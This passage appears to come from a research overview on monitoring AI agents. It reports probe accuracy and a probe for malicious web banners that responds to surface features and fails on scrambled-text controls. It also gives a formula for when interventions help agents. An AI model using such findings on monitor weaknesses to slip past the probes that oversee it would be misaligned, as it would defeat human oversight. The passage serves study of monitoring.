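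On real benchmarks, such a predictor reached 0.945. When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors, including probes, scored 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early to save computation became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. A safety monitor has a different aim, and knowing that a task is risky can be enough reason to send it to a human reviewer.

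Other probes react to surface features. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to detect malicious banners on web pages. It separated pages with these banners from clean pages almost perfectly, but could not reliably distinguish the banners from otherwise identical ones with scrambled text. The comparison used only 20 pairs, so the probe may still have a moderate ability to tell them apart.

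Even an accurate alarm can make an agent less successful. Let f be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervening raises the success rate only if f · r is greater than (1 − f) · d, or

f > d / (r + d)

An intervention that rescues 20% of failing runs and ruins 10% of successful ones helps only if the agent fails more than a third of the time. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested this rule on several benchmarks. On HotPotQA, where agents usually succeeded, no intervention did better than leaving the agents alone. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, above the calculated threshold of 82%, and no intervention made its performance worse.

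Gao did not measure what happens after an alarm. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends checking whether the action an alarm triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise a monitor could get credit for a success that a second attempt would have produced without any alarm.
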